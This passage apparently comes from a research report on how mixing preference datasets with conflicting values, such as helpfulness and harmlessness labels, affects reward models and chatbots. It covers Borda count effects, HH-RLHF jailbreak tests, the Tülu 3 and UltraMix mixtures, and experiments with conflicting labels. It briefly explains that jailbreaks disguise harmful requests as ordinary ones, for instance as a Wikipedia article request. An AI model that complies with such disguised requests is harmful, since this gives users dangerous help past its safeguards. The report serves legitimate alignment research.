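Suppose a user asks how to open a locked door without a key. The model can give full instructions, give a partial answer that explains how locks work and suggests a locksmith, or refuse. Labelers for one dataset, which supplies 60% of the labels, rank the full answer first, the partial answer second and the refusal last. Labelers for the other dataset rank the partial answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

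| Response | Beats the full answer | Beats the partial answer | Beats the refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Partial answer | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The partial answer gets the highest score, although 60% of the labels prefer the full answer to it. If the data had contained no refusals, the full answer would have scored higher. Which answer scores highest can therefore depend on what other responses the mixture includes.

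The partial answer may be a sensible compromise, but the Borda count does not reflect how much is at stake for each group. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students. The few who need the grant would benefit greatly, but training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. When datasets are mixed, a label from someone who thinks a response is dangerous counts no more than one from someone who finds it slightly dull.

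### When the model can learn both rules

A reward model can learn conflicting preferences without averaging them if the prompt shows which ones apply. PKU-SafeRLHF's prompts are mostly questions about harmful acts, while the Reddit prompts are forum posts, so a large enough model could learn to favor refusals for the first kind and direct answers for the second. The conflict would then matter mainly for prompts that could have come from either dataset.

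Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such a mixture using the two parts of HH-RLHF. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harmlessness labels and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each model scored one safe and one harmful response to every jailbreak.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Predicts the choice in ordinary helpfulness pairs |
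|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

On ordinary requests, the combined model scored only 4.4 points lower than the model trained on helpfulness alone, so it seems to have applied the right rule. On jailbreaks, its results were about halfway between those of the other two models. Jailbreaks often disguise a harmful request as an ordinary one, such as a request for a Wikipedia article on the subject, so they resemble both kinds of training prompt. The researchers conclude that combining competing goals in a single reward model is one cause of jailbreaks. The combined model was still much safer than the one trained on helpfulness alone.

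One proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The range is wide when one group of labelers would like the response and another would reject it. In one version, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness labels, 77% with the harmlessness labels and only 53% with both. The drop reveals a conflict even if nobody recorded where the labels came from.

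Ranking responses by the low end of their score range cut the preference for harmful responses to 13.4% in the best version, with 66.2% accuracy on ordinary requests. However, someone who mixes public datasets already knows where each pair came from, so they could train a separate reward model on each dataset and decide openly how to weight each one.

### The profile of the Tülu 3 mixture

Movva and colleagues also applied WIMHF to the preference mixture for Tülu 3, an open chatbot. Fifteen of the 19 features with reliable descriptions significantly predicted the labels. The table shows the main ones.

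| Feature of the response | Win-rate effect (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent, fluent language | +43 | 10% |
| Direct answer with relevant substance | +41 | 7% |
| Structured, instructional response, such as lists or steps | +27 | 23% |
| Fulfills a request that violates content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |
| No Markdown formatting | −13 | 13% |
| Refers to itself as an AI and to its abilities or limits | −20 | 10% |
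| Short, minimal response | −34 | 42% |

Most of this profile concerns basic quality and style. The penalty for short responses affects more pairs than any other feature in the table. The large effect of fluency suggests that some rejected responses were garbled.

Like the Arena votes, the mixture's labels favor responses that fulfill requests violating content guidelines. In the mixture, such responses beat refusals about 55% of the time. This could reflect a mild preference across all sources or an average of strong preferences in opposite directions. An auditor would have to measure the preference in each source separately to find out.

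### How UltraMix chose its pairs

In November 2025, Djuhera and colleagues compared five open datasets under identical training. They gave a Llama model and a Qwen model the same SFT, then used DPO to train both on each dataset separately. The table shows average scores on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction-following, math and code.

| Training data | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters |
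|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO (Tülu 3's preference data) | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO, a general-purpose collection | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five, selecting for well-written prompts, useful kinds of task and agreement between a reward model and the label. UltraMix is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and does better on key benchmarks.

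The researchers didn't select for values. They used a language model to label the prompts for safety, but treated the results as having little impact and put them in an appendix. None of the 14 tests measures refusals or positions on contested questions, so a mixture could change either one without affecting its score. Even the truthfulness test is hard to interpret, because training on Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only code, raised Llama's score by more than 9 points and Qwen's by less than one.

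Values could still have entered through the RLHFlow reward model that checked the labels. If two datasets disagree about a feature, this filter will tend to keep the pairs that match what the reward model learned from RLHFlow's data mixture. UltraMix may therefore resolve some conflicts in favor of that mixture's average preference, without anyone having chosen this. A second reward model gave similar overall results, but that doesn't rule out biases the two models share.

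### Is there direct evidence of harm?

In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that conflicting labels make training less effective. They labeled each UltraFeedback pair by one of the dataset's four criteria, such as truthfulness or helpfulness, and made versions in which 10%, 20% or 30% of these labels conflicted with the overall preference. They then trained a Llama model on each version with DPO.

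Before this training, the model beat GPT-4 in 14.0% of comparisons, adjusted for length. Training on the version with 10% conflict raised this to 21.1%, but the version with 30% conflict raised it only to 16.4%, a gain about a third as large. When training used only the 30% of pairs on which the criteria agreed most, the model reached 24.7% even at the highest level of conflict.

These results don't apply directly to conflicts over values. The researchers treat a conflicting label as an error because they assume that each pair has a correct overall preference. When Arena voters and PKU-SafeRLHF's workers disagree about refusals, there may be no correct label to restore. Keeping only the pairs that everyone agrees on would remove the disputed preferences, including any the developer wanted. The test also measured general answer quality, which can fall for reasons unrelated to values.

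The HH-RLHF experiment comes closer to a conflict over values, but it tested reward models rather than chatbots, and both sets of labels came from one company's project. Dong and colleagues' reward model trained on the full mixture got 87.8% of safety comparisons right, compared with 55.0% for a model trained on a smaller mixture with no dedicated safety data. But the two reward models were built on different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mixture.

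No published experiment seems to have trained chatbots on two public datasets with opposite preferences, separately and mixed in several proportions, and compared how they behave. The claim that such mixtures harm chatbots is therefore an inference from the datasets' profiles, the Borda count result and these narrower tests. A direct experiment would need to test the chatbots on requests unlike those in either dataset, because a model that has learned to recognize each dataset's prompts could look consistent on familiar ones.
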